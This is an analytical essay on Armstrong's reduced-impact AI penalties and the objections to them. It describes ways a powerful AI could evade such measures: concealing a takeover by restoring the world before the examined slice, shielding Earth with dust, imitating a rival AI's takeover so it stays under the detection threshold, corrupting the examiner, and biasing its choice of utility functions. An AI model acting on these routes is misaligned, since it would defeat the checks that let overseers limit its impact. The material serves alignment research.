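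The formula takes its maximum over complete sets of answers, so it does not describe the box in the drawing. A box limits how far each variable can move, which would require a maximum over variables. Armstrong's comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggest how this mismatch arose. He wanted a change in any one attribute to be enough to trigger the penalty, and compared a penalty without this property to a guard who reports that every camera is clear except camera 5, which has broken for some reason. He hoped to achieve this sensitivity by treating worlds that differ in a single answer as entirely distinct. One changed answer is then enough to put a world in another cell, but the probability is divided among so many cells that a change in any one of them is tiny.

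Naiff and Goel rewrite the twenty-billion measure in a form closer to the drawing. They list the features of the actual and baseline states, find the largest difference in any feature, and take the expected value of that difference. But this brings back the hurricane problem unless they also specify how to pair the two states. If two imagined futures each contain 20 independent coin tosses, at least one toss will almost certainly differ between them, even if the AI does nothing. Comparing the probability of each feature and then taking the largest change avoids this.

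A feature-by-feature comparison can also fail to penalize the AI for gaining control over how the features are related. The AI could arrange for one coin toss to decide all 20 features, so that they are either all yes or all no. Each would still have an even chance of being yes, so the penalty would be zero.

Taylor et al. (2016), in a survey of research problems in AI alignment, describe the approach more generally as a divergence between two distributions of a summary V. They mention the earth mover's distance, which treats each forecast as a pile of earth. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved multiplied by how far it goes. If the distance between two cells is the number of features on which they differ, the 20-feature example gives these results:

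| What the AI does | Largest change in any cell | Sum of changes over all cells | Largest change in any one feature | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes 1 feature | 0.00000095 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixes 10 features | 0.00098 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Fixes all 20 features | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Makes all 20 features agree | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 8.2 |

The sum responds to all four interventions but soon nears its maximum. With a billion even-chance features, an AI that moved each of them from 50% to 50.01% would score about 1.997, nearly the same as if it had made ten of them certain. It would then have little reason to keep its other effects small. The earth mover's distance keeps growing as the AI changes more, so it is the most promising of the four measures.

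It also requires deciding how much each feature counts. If every feature counts equally, the extinction in the earlier example has a distance of 1, and fixing ten coin tosses has a distance of 5, so someone has to give being alive more weight than a coin toss. Taylor et al. suggest that the AI might derive the features from its own model of the world instead of people selecting them, but this would not settle their weights. Their main objection is that the distance does not separate side effects from the intended benefits of the task, so an AI that built a house might keep the owner out of it.

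Yudkowsky makes the point about weights in general terms in *low impact*, calling the choice of which variables are important "value-laden". Naiff and Goel support it with an example that Armstrong published in 2021. In it, an AI realises that its work has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. Sorting the world into large physical objects is therefore not enough, because people care much more about some objects than about far bigger ones.

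### How much it matters that the AI is on

Armstrong's next idea does not require a list of physical quantities. The goal of a low-impact AI should reveal little about the future, and the fact that the AI is on should likewise be no more informative than many other facts. The designers could therefore penalise the AI according to how much that fact reveals about the future.

In 2012 he compared X with the evidence e, everything the AI had observed so far. Evidence is often redundant, so he could not require X to be less informative than each item of it. Someone who has watched twenty trillion lolcat videos learns almost nothing from one more. In his "absolute" version, the AI would compress the evidence to remove the repetition, then compare the importance of X with that of a typical remaining bit. It would incur a penalty if X was more important.

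Compression created another difficulty, because if the aim is to keep track of every particle, all the remaining bits matter about equally. A different plant in Armstrong's garden would disturb the particles around it, and within eight minutes it would have affected the positions of atoms in the sun. The name of the next US president is more important than the name of the plant only to a forecaster who ignores such details. Armstrong illustrated this with two gases in adjoining compartments of equal size, just before someone removes the partition. The average pressure helps to predict the mixture, while the separate pressures soon cease to matter. An AI that thought in terms of averages would thus have a coarse graining of its own, and some facts would be more important to it than others.

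The relative version is based on whether X changes the importance of everything else, rather than on how important X itself is. Suppose a complicated combination of lights and sounds could take control of a human mind. In a year without a superintelligence, this fact would matter less than who would be the next president. If a superintelligence meant to take over that year, the fact would matter more, because the AI could exploit the weakness and the election might never take place. A penalty on such reversals would require the AI to rely only on facts that would have been important anyway, and to about the same degree. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong called this "potentially a very powerful measure" and thought that getting around it would be an immense challenge even for a superintelligence. But he had no clear way to measure importance. His best suggestion was to vary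 the evidence slightly and see how much the forecasts changed.

Armstrong and Levinstein measure importance by what is at stake. They take a large set of utility functions, written u′ to distinguish them from the active goal u, and a large set of facts that are compatible with both X and ¬X. For each utility function and each selection S of those facts, the AI works out how much the expected value of u′ depends on X. The penalty is the largest difference it finds:

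R = max over u′ and S of |E(u′|S,X) − E(u′|S,¬X)|

The facts in S reveal effects that cancel out on average. For example, an AI might plan to increase a region's harvest if the winter had been wet and reduce it by the same amount if it had been dry. If both kinds of winter were equally likely, the expected harvest would not change. Once S includes the fact that the winter was wet, the increase appears.

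The paper keeps the relative version only as half a sentence, which says that one could instead check how important other facts are once X is known, and gives no formula for it. One possible formula takes the change in the expected value of u′ on learning S when the AI is on and subtracts the corresponding change when the AI is off. The result cannot exceed 2R, because it equals the difference between two quantities that the paper's formula already limits to R. On this reading, an AI that kept R low would also preserve the relative importance of other facts, so the paper may have kept more of the idea than it appears to.

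The formula needs some repairs first, including giving every utility function the same range, such as 0 to 1. Multiplying all of a utility function's values by a thousand doesn't change the preferences it represents, so without a common range the maximum would depend mainly on which function happened to have the largest numbers.

The condition on the facts is also too weak. Suppose a technician has bet on a coin toss and will win on heads if the AI is on, or on tails if it is off. "The technician won" is compatible with both X and ¬X. Given that she won, a utility function equal to 1 for heads and 0 for tails has an expected value of 1 if the AI is on and 0 if it is off, so R is at its maximum before the AI has done anything. A footnote in the paper excludes utility functions that depend directly on X, but this one depends directly only on the coin. Using only facts settled before the switch-on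 would prevent the problem, and Armstrong's evidence e in 2012 had met that requirement.

Choosing the utility functions is another way of choosing a coarse graining, and how much the designers need to know about human values depends on that choice. If they leave out the facts S for simplicity and admit every utility function with values between 0 and 1, one such function will assign 1 to worlds that contain the AI and 0 to all others, so R will always be 1. Excluding only that function would make no difference, because others track X almost as closely through the positions of atoms. If they admit every function that depends only on the answers to the twenty billion questions, R is exactly half of the 2012 sum. If they admit only functions that each depend on a single yes/no feature, R is the largest change in any one feature.

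Armstrong and Levinstein suggest letting the AI, or some other superintelligence, choose a class of functions that probably contains actual or possible human utility functions, or something close to them. They would add a variety of other functions to guard against unforeseen weaknesses. The suggestion relies on a good understanding of people, which low impact was supposed to make unnecessary. It also relies on an honest choice, and an AI that already had the goal u would have a reason to choose functions that its plans did not affect. The designers would therefore have to obtain the class before giving the AI that goal, or obtain it from a system without that goal.

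Even so, they would need to know much less than if they were specifying what the AI should bring about. They would not have to decide which of the functions was right, how to trade one against another, or even whether a change was good or bad, because replacing u′ with −u′ leaves R the same. Naiff and Goel make a similar argument about learning impact from people. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that the invasion of Poland had a large impact, whatever each thought of it. If people disagree about the size of an impact, the AI can act on the highest estimate. It can also use substitutes for the things people value. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect many things they do care about.

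The drawback of this caution is that the maximum does not distinguish between large and small concerns. If one function depends only on whether a particular person survives, that person's death and the extinction of humanity both score 1. A cure for that person's illness could score almost as much, because improvements count as changes too. The designers could reduce the value range of narrower functions, but they would then be deciding how much each concern matters. The measure therefore depends on human values for both the choice of functions and their scale, although the designers can leave open which outcomes are best. Later impact measures also use sets of goals, but most are based on how well the agent could pursue each goal, not on the value it expects the world to have.

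### Comparing the shapes of the forecasts

Both approaches so far require someone to decide what matters. Armstrong also considered ignoring what the possible worlds contain. Without a powerful AI, the future is uncertain and the probability is spread over many possible worlds, whereas with a powerful AI that pursues its goal without restraint, most of the probability should fall on worlds that suit the goal. The AI could therefore compare the shapes of the two probability distributions without matching any world in one to a world in the other.

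*The mathematics of reduced impact* lists the usual statistical descriptions of a forecast, such as the mean, the variance, the highest probability, and the number and form of the peaks. It also suggests multiplying both forecasts by an independent weighting of the worlds, such as one that favours worlds with simple descriptions, and checking that the results still have similar shapes. Some of the statistical descriptions, including the variance, require a defined distance between worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein would like the shapes to remain similar under a wide variety of natural distances.

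In the 2012 post, Armstrong also suggested comparing how much information it takes to describe each forecast. The two descriptions should be about equally long, and someone who already had the forecast given X should need little more information to describe the forecast given ¬X. He saw a loophole in this too. The shortest description of the world given X might be the AI's source code plus the statement that it is on. That could be very short however much the AI changed, so he proposed requiring descriptions considerably shorter than the source code, which would lose some detail.

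The probabilities in a forecast can stay the same even if the futures they describe are completely different. Suppose that without the AI there are a million equally likely futures, all with people in them. An AI could kill everyone and then use a random number generator to choose among a million equally likely ways of arranging what was left. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that they do not know whether an AI could produce a forecast that was formally similar to the baseline but served its goal in practice, and they hope that a sufficiently thorough statistical description would prevent it. In this example, any statistic that depended only on the probabilities would be the same with or without the AI, so adding more such statistics would not help.

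Desirable changes can also alter the shape of the forecast. A commenter in 2012 asked about an AI that protects the Earth from asteroids and comets. It would be meant to make a disaster less likely, so the forecast should keep the same peaks but at different heights. Armstrong agreed that the intuition did not hold for such an AI.

The standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

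D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w)/Q(w)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the average extra surprise of someone who expects Q when P is correct. It is infinite if P allows something that Q rules out. The forecast given ¬X allows worlds without the AI, which the forecast given X rules out, so the divergence is infinite whatever the AI does. Armstrong had already rejected the measure in 2012 because it requires the worlds in the two forecasts to match up.

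The objection is decisive for exact worlds but not for coarse cells. In the 20-feature example, let P be the forecast given X and Q the forecast given ¬X. The divergence is 1 bit if the AI fixes one feature, 10 bits if it fixes ten, 20 bits if it fixes them all and 19 bits if it makes all 20 agree. Unlike the paper's maximum, the divergence therefore grows with the extent of the AI's control. Swapping P and Q makes the divergence infinite as soon as the AI fixes a feature, because the AI has ruled out something that the baseline allows.

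Armstrong and Levinstein look for a replacement that works on exact worlds. They mention bounded Bregman divergences, which are often used to measure the generalised information needed to move from one distribution to another. A Bregman divergence is defined by a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards, and measures how far the graph at P lies above the tangent drawn at Q. A suitable function gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sum of the squared probabilities gives the squared distance, Σ (P(w) − Q(w))², which never exceeds 2.

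Being bounded prevents infinite penalties, but the forecasts still have no worlds in common. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps, is bounded too, and for exact worlds it is always at its maximum of 1. The squared distance can be multiplied out:

Σ (P(w) − Q(w))² = Σ P(w)² + Σ Q(w)² − 2 Σ P(w)Q(w)

Only the last term compares the two forecasts world by world, and it is always zero because every world has probability zero under at least one of them. The second term depends only on the baseline, so the AI cannot change it. That leaves Σ P(w)², the chance that two independent draws from the forecast given X would produce the same world. This sum measures how concentrated that forecast is and does not measure whether the future resembles the one without the AI.

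An AI under this penalty would have a reason to make the future less predictable. If each forecast consists of N equally likely worlds, the squared distance is 2/N. If the AI tosses a fair coin that would not otherwise have been tossed, it doubles the number of worlds in its own forecast and reduces the squared distance to 1.5/N. Ten tosses reduce that forecast's contribution to the penalty by a factor of 1,024. The AI could take over the world and use a random number generator to offset the resulting loss of uncertainty.

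The same difficulty arises with squares and with any other Bregman divergence that adds up a separate contribution from each world. When the forecasts do not overlap, the divergence is either infinite or splits into one part that depends only on P and another that depends only on Q. Bregman divergences that include a measure of similarity between worlds can avoid this split, because a world with the AI can then count as close to a world without it. They could distinguish a future with one extra paperclip from a future without people, but only if someone had first specified which worlds are similar, as the twenty billion questions were meant to do.

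## Penalties on leaving detectable traces

With the penalties described so far, the AI looks forward and works out how much its being on would change a forecast. Armstrong also tried looking back. If someone examined the world long after the AI had finished, how much could they learn about whether it had ever run? Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two questions. If S is a description of the future, then

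P(S|X) / P(S) = P(X|S) / P(X)

If X makes S twice as likely, then finding S makes X twice as likely. So if an AI hardly changes a forecaster's predictions, an investigator will also find hardly any evidence of it.

Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate this with an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London of whom no record survives. If someone today has a partial description of this person and all the available evidence, and still cannot tell whether the person existed, the person's impact was very low. This works only if the description leaves out details that would be impossible to verify however great the person's impact. For example, nobody can now tell whether there was a serial killer called Jack the Ripper who had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, because nobody can verify the number of hairs. The formal versions avoid this problem by testing only whether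 X happened.

This approach doesn't need a list of features or a set of utility functions, because it counts every kind of trace, whether in people, rocks or starlight. It also counts harmless traces as impact, so it would penalise an AI that did nothing except engrave its name on the moon. Armstrong therefore offered undetectability as a sufficient but not necessary condition for reduced impact.

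### From a region to a slice

In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* the evidence was everything in a region F of space and time, which began two hours after the start of the experiment. Armstrong wrote the penalty for a world w as

R(w) = |P(w_F|X) − P(w_F|¬X)|

where w_F is the part of w that lies inside F. The AI adds this up over all worlds, with some reasonable weighting. Leaving the box out of F removes the obstacle to comparing exact worlds. A world with a paperclip in the box and a world without one have different pasts, but after the explosion they may have the same future, and that future can have a positive probability under both forecasts.

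If each distinct future counts once, the total R runs from 0 to 2. X had even odds in this experiment, so an ideal reasoner who saw all of F would guess correctly whether the disciple had run with probability 1/2 + R/4, which is half the time when R is 0 and always when R is 2. The February penalty therefore already measured detectability, although Armstrong presented it as a difference between forecasts.

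A commenter objected that the AI might make its paperclip and then very carefully take over the universe to ensure that nobody ever found out about either. Armstrong answered that secrecy from people would not help, because the AI makes both forecasts itself and knows what it has planned. If it could not see the difference between the two futures, it could not plan a takeover either. The commenter replied that the AI might know about the difference and still find it small enough to accept. Armstrong is right under the sum above, since a secret takeover and an open one both score close to 2 if the AI is sure of succeeding. But the sum reaches its maximum so easily that a paperclip somebody noticed might also score close to 2. The commenter's more general point was that weakening the penalty in any way that permits the paperclip might also permit the cover-up.

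Nine months later, in *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong replaced the region with a slice of the future, 50 years after the switch-on and perhaps a metre thick. Any influence the AI has on the more distant future must pass through this slice. Here S stands for the position and velocity of every particle in the slice, with some noise. The noise is necessary because, if physical laws are deterministic, an ideal reasoner could use exact data to calculate the whole past and find the AI in it.

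### An examiner that nobody builds

The AI might fool human investigators, or there might be none left, so Armstrong based the examination on an imaginary, much better version of the AI's own reasoning. He distinguished P, an ideal probability estimator with almost unlimited time and memory, from P′, the limited estimator the AI actually has.

P′ only has to predict roughly what P would conclude, without anyone running P. For example, it might estimate how much less uncertain P would be about some question. Armstrong called this a reflection principle, and the paper cites a 2013 draft by Christiano, Yudkowsky and two others, on defining truth in probabilistic logic, for the same ability.

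When a commenter complained that P was in effect omniscient and could run the laws of physics backwards, Armstrong replied that P has unlimited computing power but only limited information. It has the background knowledge from before the switch-on, which he called B, and the noisy data from one slice. The November penalty is

R = E′[ P(S|X,B) / P(S|¬X,B) ]

where E′ is an average that the AI calculates with P′. For each action it might take, the AI imagines the slices that could result, estimates how much more likely P would find each of them given X than given ¬X, and averages these ratios. A ratio of 1 means that the slice contains no evidence either way.

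The AI has to average over futures in which it ran. Suppose a single yes/no reading has a 0.5 chance of being yes without the AI and a 0.6 chance with it. Dividing the probability with the AI by the probability without it gives a ratio of 1.2 for a yes and 0.8 for a no. Over futures with the AI, the average ratio is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04. Over futures without it, the average is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, and it would still be 1 if the AI had made a yes almost certain. Averaged over futures with the AI, R is 1 when the AI leaves no trace and higher otherwise.

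An AI with only this penalty would try to behave as if it had never run. If it also has a goal, it can take actions whose effects are indistinguishable from normal variation. Armstrong imagined a steady stream of paperclips passing through the AI's room while people counted them carelessly. The AI could add a few, and nobody could tell 50 years later.

One reader wondered whether this was any easier than coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. The reader argued that anyone who could specify an ideal reasoner, a limited one that predicts it, and a reference to arbitrary physical data would have solved much of that problem too. Armstrong answered that extrapolated volition also requires extracting, combining and extending people's preferences, which nobody knew how to do even in principle,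 whereas reduced impact "requires that we solve physics and position". His answer is a fair defence of the slice, which people can specify without settling any moral question, but it leaves P and P′ as assumptions.

The November ratio has a different problem as well, because its denominator can come very close to zero, which makes the penalty vast. In *low impact*, Yudkowsky recalls his alarm at an impact penalty with the same weakness, which somebody had written on a whiteboard as a fraction. Its denominator was nearly zero in some imaginable universes, so an agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on further reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties. Yudkowsky does not say whose formula it was.

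For example, suppose the AI thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving a certain mark on the world, and that without the AI the mark would appear with probability 10⁻²⁰. If the mark appears, the ratio is 10¹⁴. Multiplying this ratio by one in a million adds 100 million to the expected penalty, whereas an AI that leaves no trace has a penalty of 1. If the mark were impossible without the AI, the penalty would be infinite. Yudkowsky's rule is that a penalty must not grow faster than the probability of incurring it shrinks, and here it grows much faster.

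Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over futures with the AI, which gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, would prevent most of this. The same mark would then add only about 0.000014, using base-10 logarithms. Armstrong's objection to the divergence in *The mathematics of reduced impact* is much weaker for a slice decades after the AI has gone, since the same slice can follow from a past with or without the AI. The divergence is still infinite if the AI might leave something that could not exist without it.

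### How much data the examiner would need

Any computer leaves a trace by giving off heat and radiation, which an examiner with enough data might always detect. The proposal Armstrong worked out with Yudkowsky therefore allows the AI to leave as much of a trace as a harmless program does.

Two similarly shielded rooms each contain a computer. One runs "run-e", a simple program that calculates the digits of the number e until somebody deletes it. The other runs Clippy, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. Whether each program starts depends on the same kind of random event. Fifty years later, a hypothetical superintelligence samples data about the universe at random until it has strong evidence on whether each program ran. Clippy has reduced impact if the superintelligence would expect to need as much data to reach a likelihood ratio of 90 to 1 on whether Clippy ran as on whether run-e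 ran.

Armstrong used likelihood ratios because the two programs might not have exactly the same chance of starting. The ratio measures only what the evidence adds, so a small difference in the starting chances does not affect it. Random sampling makes the test sensitive to how widely the traces have spread. If Clippy had run unchecked, the superintelligence would soon come across paperclips, planets with no unprocessed iron in their crusts, or light carrying images of paperclip factories. It would therefore answer the question about Clippy long before the one about run-e.

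Armstrong described an obvious way to cheat, in which Clippy could take over, find out whether run-e had run, and spread the answer across the universe along with its paperclips. Evidence about run-e would then be as easy to find as evidence about Clippy, so the two would have equal and enormous impacts. He proposed counting only independent evidence, meaning evidence about run-e that is not also evidence about Clippy. Planets covered with the message "run-e lived!" would not count, because they would also be strong evidence that Clippy had run.

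He thought the point needed more work, and nobody commented on the post. The answer seems sound in principle, because anything that appears only when Clippy runs is evidence about Clippy. It would be simpler, though, to measure run-e's traces in the forecast in which Clippy never starts, because Clippy cannot add anything there, by broadcasting or otherwise.

The paper drops run-e. Armstrong and Levinstein start with a plain difference between probabilities,

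R = E′( |P(g|X,B) − P(g|¬X,B)| )

where g is what the slice contains, and they want R to be 0. As a condition this is reasonable, since R is 0 if the two forecasts are identical. As a quantity to subtract from the AI's score it hardly works, for the same reason as the paper's maximum over cells: any detailed record is extremely improbable with or without the AI. Suppose the slice has 1,000 independent yes/no readings, each with an even chance of being yes, and the AI raises every one of those chances to 0.99. The average difference is about 0.000000002. If g is instead a broad event, such as whether anyone is alive, the difference can be large, but then someone has to choose the events.

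Armstrong and Levinstein give another reason for going further, which is that an unbounded reasoner with the whole slice might detect any AI, however little it did. The figures bear them out. If the AI shifts each reading only from 0.5 to 0.501, an examiner with 100 million readings can be practically certain that it ran. They therefore have P receive the data gradually. Let ρ be a proportion between 0 and 1, and let g_ρ be a random sample containing that share of the data. Their equation (3) sets R to the smallest ρ for which

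E′[ P(g_ρ|X,B) / P(g_ρ|¬X,B) ] > 10 or E′[ P(g_ρ|¬X,B) / P(g_ρ|X,B) ] > 10

They acknowledge that the 10 is somewhat arbitrary. If the averages are over futures in which the AI ran, only the first condition has any effect, because the inverted ratio in the second can never average more than 1.

The penalty in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, U = u − μR, has the wrong sign. They correctly describe R as the amount of information P would need to notice the difference. An AI with a large impact is quick to detect, so its R is smaller than that of an AI with a small impact. Subtracting R therefore penalizes the AI with the small impact more.

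In this example, which is not in the paper, a slice contains a million independent yes-or-no readings, each with an even chance of being yes without the AI. If the AI changes that chance to p, each reading multiplies the expected ratio by 2[p² + (1 − p)²]. That factor is 1.9604 when p is 0.99, 1.04 when p is 0.6, and 1.000004 when p is 0.501. The second column gives the number of readings at which the expected ratio first exceeds 10.

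| Chance of a yes if the AI ran | Readings needed | R in equation (3) | 1 − ρ | log₁₀(1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 0.000004 | 0.999996 | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 59 | 0.000059 | 0.999941 | 4.2 |
| 0.501 | about 576,000 | 0.576 | 0.424 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 (no trace) | never enough | undefined | 0 | 0 |

With μ at 1, the AI loses 0.576 points for barely disturbing the world but 0.000004 for leaving traces in nearly every reading. Raising μ, the natural response to an AI that seems too bold, would give it a stronger incentive to leave detectable traces. An AI that left no trace would do worst, because no value of ρ would meet the condition, and mathematicians usually treat the minimum of an empty set as infinite.

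The error probably came from combining two earlier proposals. In November 2013 Armstrong subtracted a ratio that rises as the AI becomes easier to detect. In March 2014 he used an amount of data that falls as the AI becomes easier to detect, but he compared it with the amount for run-e rather than subtracting it. The paper subtracts the amount of data. When Armstrong and Levinstein later add the AI's message to the conditions, so that the AI can send it without penalty, they repeat the error.

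The designers can easily fix this mistake by setting ρ to 1 when the threshold is never reached and using 1 − ρ as the penalty, as in the fourth column. This puts the four cases in the right order but gives the first two almost the same penalty. In a slice with vastly more than a million readings, the third case would get almost the same penalty too. Using the logarithm of 1/ρ instead, as in the last column, keeps the penalties for these three cases clearly different.

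Equation (3) also averages a ratio, so a few unusually lopsided samples pull up the average. When p is 0.6, the expected ratio reaches 10 after 59 readings, but an examiner who had taken that many would typically have a ratio of only about 3. If P averaged the logarithm of the ratio instead, the average would take about 115 readings to reach the logarithm of 10.

### Forty-nine years without an examination

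The strongest objection in the *Reduced impact AI* thread came from a commenter who pointed out that, before the slice, the AI could run amok for 49 years and then use the last year to put everything back as it would have been.

Armstrong answered that, to do this, the AI would have to return materials to their places, reconstruct 49 years of art and engineering, and create people and whole societies with false memories. It would also have to deal with the light that had already left the Earth, which nothing could overtake. It might surround the solar system with mirrors before it began, but then it would have to hide the mirrors and the absence of the material it had used to make them. It would have to do all this well enough to deceive an intelligence greater than its own. Armstrong added that the designers could make S less noisy further from the Earth, where escaping light would reveal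 what the AI had done.

The commenter accepted that concealment would be very difficult but thought the AI would still have a reason to try. In Armstrong's comet example, the AI might choose laser coordinates that broke the comet into a dense cloud of dust around the Earth. The dust would screen the planet from the rest of the universe for 49 years while the AI simulated the history it had to restore. Armstrong said he would have to think about that.

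This gap did not exist in February, when the region F covered everything from two hours onwards and the AI would have had to undo its takeover within that time. Armstrong said he chose 50 years to be sure that no trace of the room's contents would remain. He could have used an earlier slice if the room were destroyed thoroughly enough, but he wanted to move away from bombs and clouds of antimatter. An earlier slice would reveal a takeover sooner but would also be more likely to include harmless traces of the room.

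The commenter also suggested a second slice at 60 years, in case the AI introduced a bias too subtle for P to notice at 50, such as a slight change in the odds of later AI development. Armstrong liked this and proposed using the whole interval between the two slices. This would help with effects that emerge late, but an interval starting at 50 years would still not cover the first 49.

Armstrong's reply to the 49-year objection is convincing for a takeover, which leaves too much to clean up, but much less convincing for harms that leave little behind. The same commenter noted that the AI could simulate people without restriction, and Armstrong, who answered most of the other points, did not answer that one. If simulated people can suffer, the AI could cause a great deal of suffering inside its room in the hour before its memory is overwritten, and leave no evidence. Armstrong mentioned that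 such an AI could make people's deaths more pleasant in ways that nobody could later detect, and by the same reasoning it could make them less pleasant. Undetectability therefore ensures that the AI has little effect on the world after the slice, but not that it did little harm before it.

### Noise and deception

One commenter argued that the designers would also have to get the amount of noise in S exactly right. With too much noise, the AI could hide a takeover from P. With too little, P would detect the AI whatever it did, the ratio would always be far from 1, and there would be no reason to think that reducing the ratio would still reduce impact.

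Armstrong thought that after 50 years even slight noise would hide what had happened in the room, while no plausible amount would hide an AI expanding across the universe, if only because people would have recorded it and broadcast messages about it. He expected any mistake to be on the safe side, with P detecting too much and the AI doing nothing. But doing nothing is not always the best way to lower the ratio. If the room would leave a detectable trace of heat, the AI has a reason to go out and remove it. The comparison with run-e avoids most of this problem, because a trace that any computer would leave does not count against the AI.

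Another participant suggested that the AI might attack the examiner, P, by planting something in S that damaged P or persuaded it to lie, or by leaving a more powerful AI there for P to set free. Armstrong replied that nothing physical can harm P because it is a theoretical construction, and that no rival is more powerful than P, which has unlimited power and a single narrow task. He conceded that P′, which exists inside the AI, might be open to attack. The participant then asked whether the AI could convince P that a different project had independently built a similar AI and that the first one had never run.

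This works even if P makes no mistakes. Suppose that without the AI there is a 20% chance that a rival project's AI will take over within 50 years. The AI takes over instead and leaves exactly what the rival would have left. Every possible record in the slice is then five times as likely given X as given ¬X, because the AI has turned a 20% chance into a certainty. Even if P examines all the data, the ratio will never exceed 5. The threshold in equation (3) is 10, so this takeover would count as undetectable even with the equation's direction corrected.

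If the AI also averaged the inverted ratio over futures in which it had not run, a guaranteed takeover would fail this second condition, because the takeover would eliminate the peaceful futures that the baseline allows. The AI could still pass by raising the chance of a takeover from 20% to 93%, which keeps both averages below 10. Raising the threshold to 90 would make the test even more lenient, allowing the AI to make almost certain any disaster that already had more than about a 1.1% chance of happening. The November penalty has no threshold and does register the takeover, giving it a ratio of 5, compared with 1 for an AI that left no trace.

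Christiano proposed a more direct version in a comment on *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (Armstrong, 2015), a post about replacing emulated human brains with simpler sources of comparison. The operators would not run the AI at all in 1% of cases, and in another 1% they would run it and shred its output. The AI's penalty would depend on how well a hypothetical observer could tell these two cases apart, and the effects of the output would be a separate matter. Both events are common enough that the AI does not have to reason about a near-impossibility. If the penalty depends on how often the observer guesses correctly, it has no denominator that can approach zero and no threshold to stay under. In the takeover example, an observer who guessed that the AI had run whenever there was a takeover would be right 90% of the time, compared with 50% if the AI had left no trace.

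Christiano was not optimistic about preventing side effects this way. His version would still need to limit the observer, because an observer with enough data would nearly always be right even if the AI had done almost nothing.

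## Chaos and the incentive to cancel side effects

Every penalty so far depends on how far the future departs from the baseline. An AI can keep that distance small by leaving the world alone, or by changing the world and then offsetting the changes. In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky predicted that a powerful AI would end up doing the latter, deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the effects of its own existence and keep the world on the course it would otherwise have taken. He added that weighting some features more than others would not solve this.

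His argument relies on the butterfly effect, the tendency of tiny disturbances in a chaotic system such as the weather to grow until they affect the whole system. In his example, someone asks an oracle whether a particular computer program ever halts. The oracle answers yes, the person who reads the answer sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box and carefully destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

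### Christiano's replies

Christiano also doubted that the scheme would be very useful, but he thought this criticism failed. The penalty depends on what the AI believes, not on what happens. A few electrons moving inside a computer may well decide whether a hurricane forms next year. But if the AI cannot tell which way the influence goes, it gives the hurricane the same probability either way, and the penalty is zero. Christiano admitted that defining a goal in terms of an agent's own beliefs causes problems, but he was unsure whether they were fatal.

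He also argued that the two probabilities would be nearly equal even for a far better forecaster, because a chaotic system with many random inputs has much the same spread of outcomes whichever way any one input goes. He suggested modelling the hurricane as the result of a million yes/no events, forming if an odd number of them turn out yes. Changing any one event then always reverses the result, so the sneeze does cause or prevent the hurricane, but it changes the probability only if the forecaster already knows something about every other event.

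For example, suppose the AI is 90% sure how each of the other events will turn out. Reversing one event then shifts the probability of a hurricane by 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of other events. The shift is about 11 percentage points with 10 other events, 0.0014 points with 50, and 0.00000002 points with 100. For a universe without true randomness, Christiano appealed to Yao's XOR lemma, a result in complexity theory. According to the lemma, if an agent with limited computing power finds each of many bits slightly hard to predict, it will find their combination almost impossible to predict.

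Christiano's remaining reply does not involve chaos. If the goal u lies between 0 and 1 and the AI can always do nothing, it has no reason to accept a very large penalty. Writing R₀ for the penalty it would incur by doing nothing, the AI will never choose a plan unless

R ≤ R₀ + 1/μ

Christiano took R₀ to be 0 and μ to be 1, so the AI would accept an expected penalty of at most 1. The designers would then need a measure that reliably gave massive nanotechnology a penalty of more than 1 and gave some useful plan a much smaller one.

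Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed mainly about whether such a measure exists. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI uses nanotechnology to return the measured features to their baseline values, so a penalty on those features might hardly increase. Christiano proposed penalizing only effects outside a well-insulated box during the next hour. An AI that sent out nanotechnology would disturb the outside world immediately, while one that stayed in the box would have almost no predictable effect on it.

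Yudkowsky thought that even doing nothing might be dangerous, because an AI that always outputs nothing could still pursue its other goals through whatever the definition of "nothing" leaves open, such as the radiation from its circuits or the timing of its display. This is a fair criticism of the 2012 design, because the master AI runs whether or not its code gets through, so its radiation appears in both forecasts and cancels out. Armstrong's later design avoids the problem because the AI is off in the baseline and its radiation appears only in the forecast given X. But an idle AI then differs from an AI that never ran, so R₀ is no longer exactly zero. As R₀ grows, the AI will accept larger penalties and Christiano's argument gives less protection.

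### Effects the AI can foresee

A commenter called wedrifid objected that a hurricane has no "background probability" except in the mind of someone who does not know what will happen. He and Christiano argued about the yes/no model, but they agreed on the mathematics, which showed that the influence of one event falls off exponentially with the number of others that the forecaster is unsure about. But wedrifid thought this showed only that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict a hurricane from a sneeze, so he offered an example that would be easier to predict.

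An oracle is again asked whether a program halts. This time its answer would amount to a proof of a theorem, which would lead to a new understanding of some detail of applied physics and then to a new way of producing energy. The oracle can foresee all this, and it can also foresee that refusing to answer might be worse, because the researchers would learn from a refusal how significant the answer was. Since it must minimise its effect on the world, it takes drastic action.

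Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and said that his own example would have been similar. In it, a researcher reads the oracle's answer and predictably breaks up with their partner as a result, and the oracle goes to great lengths to reunite the couple. One predictable effect is enough for the objection to hold, no matter how many unpredictable ones cancel out.

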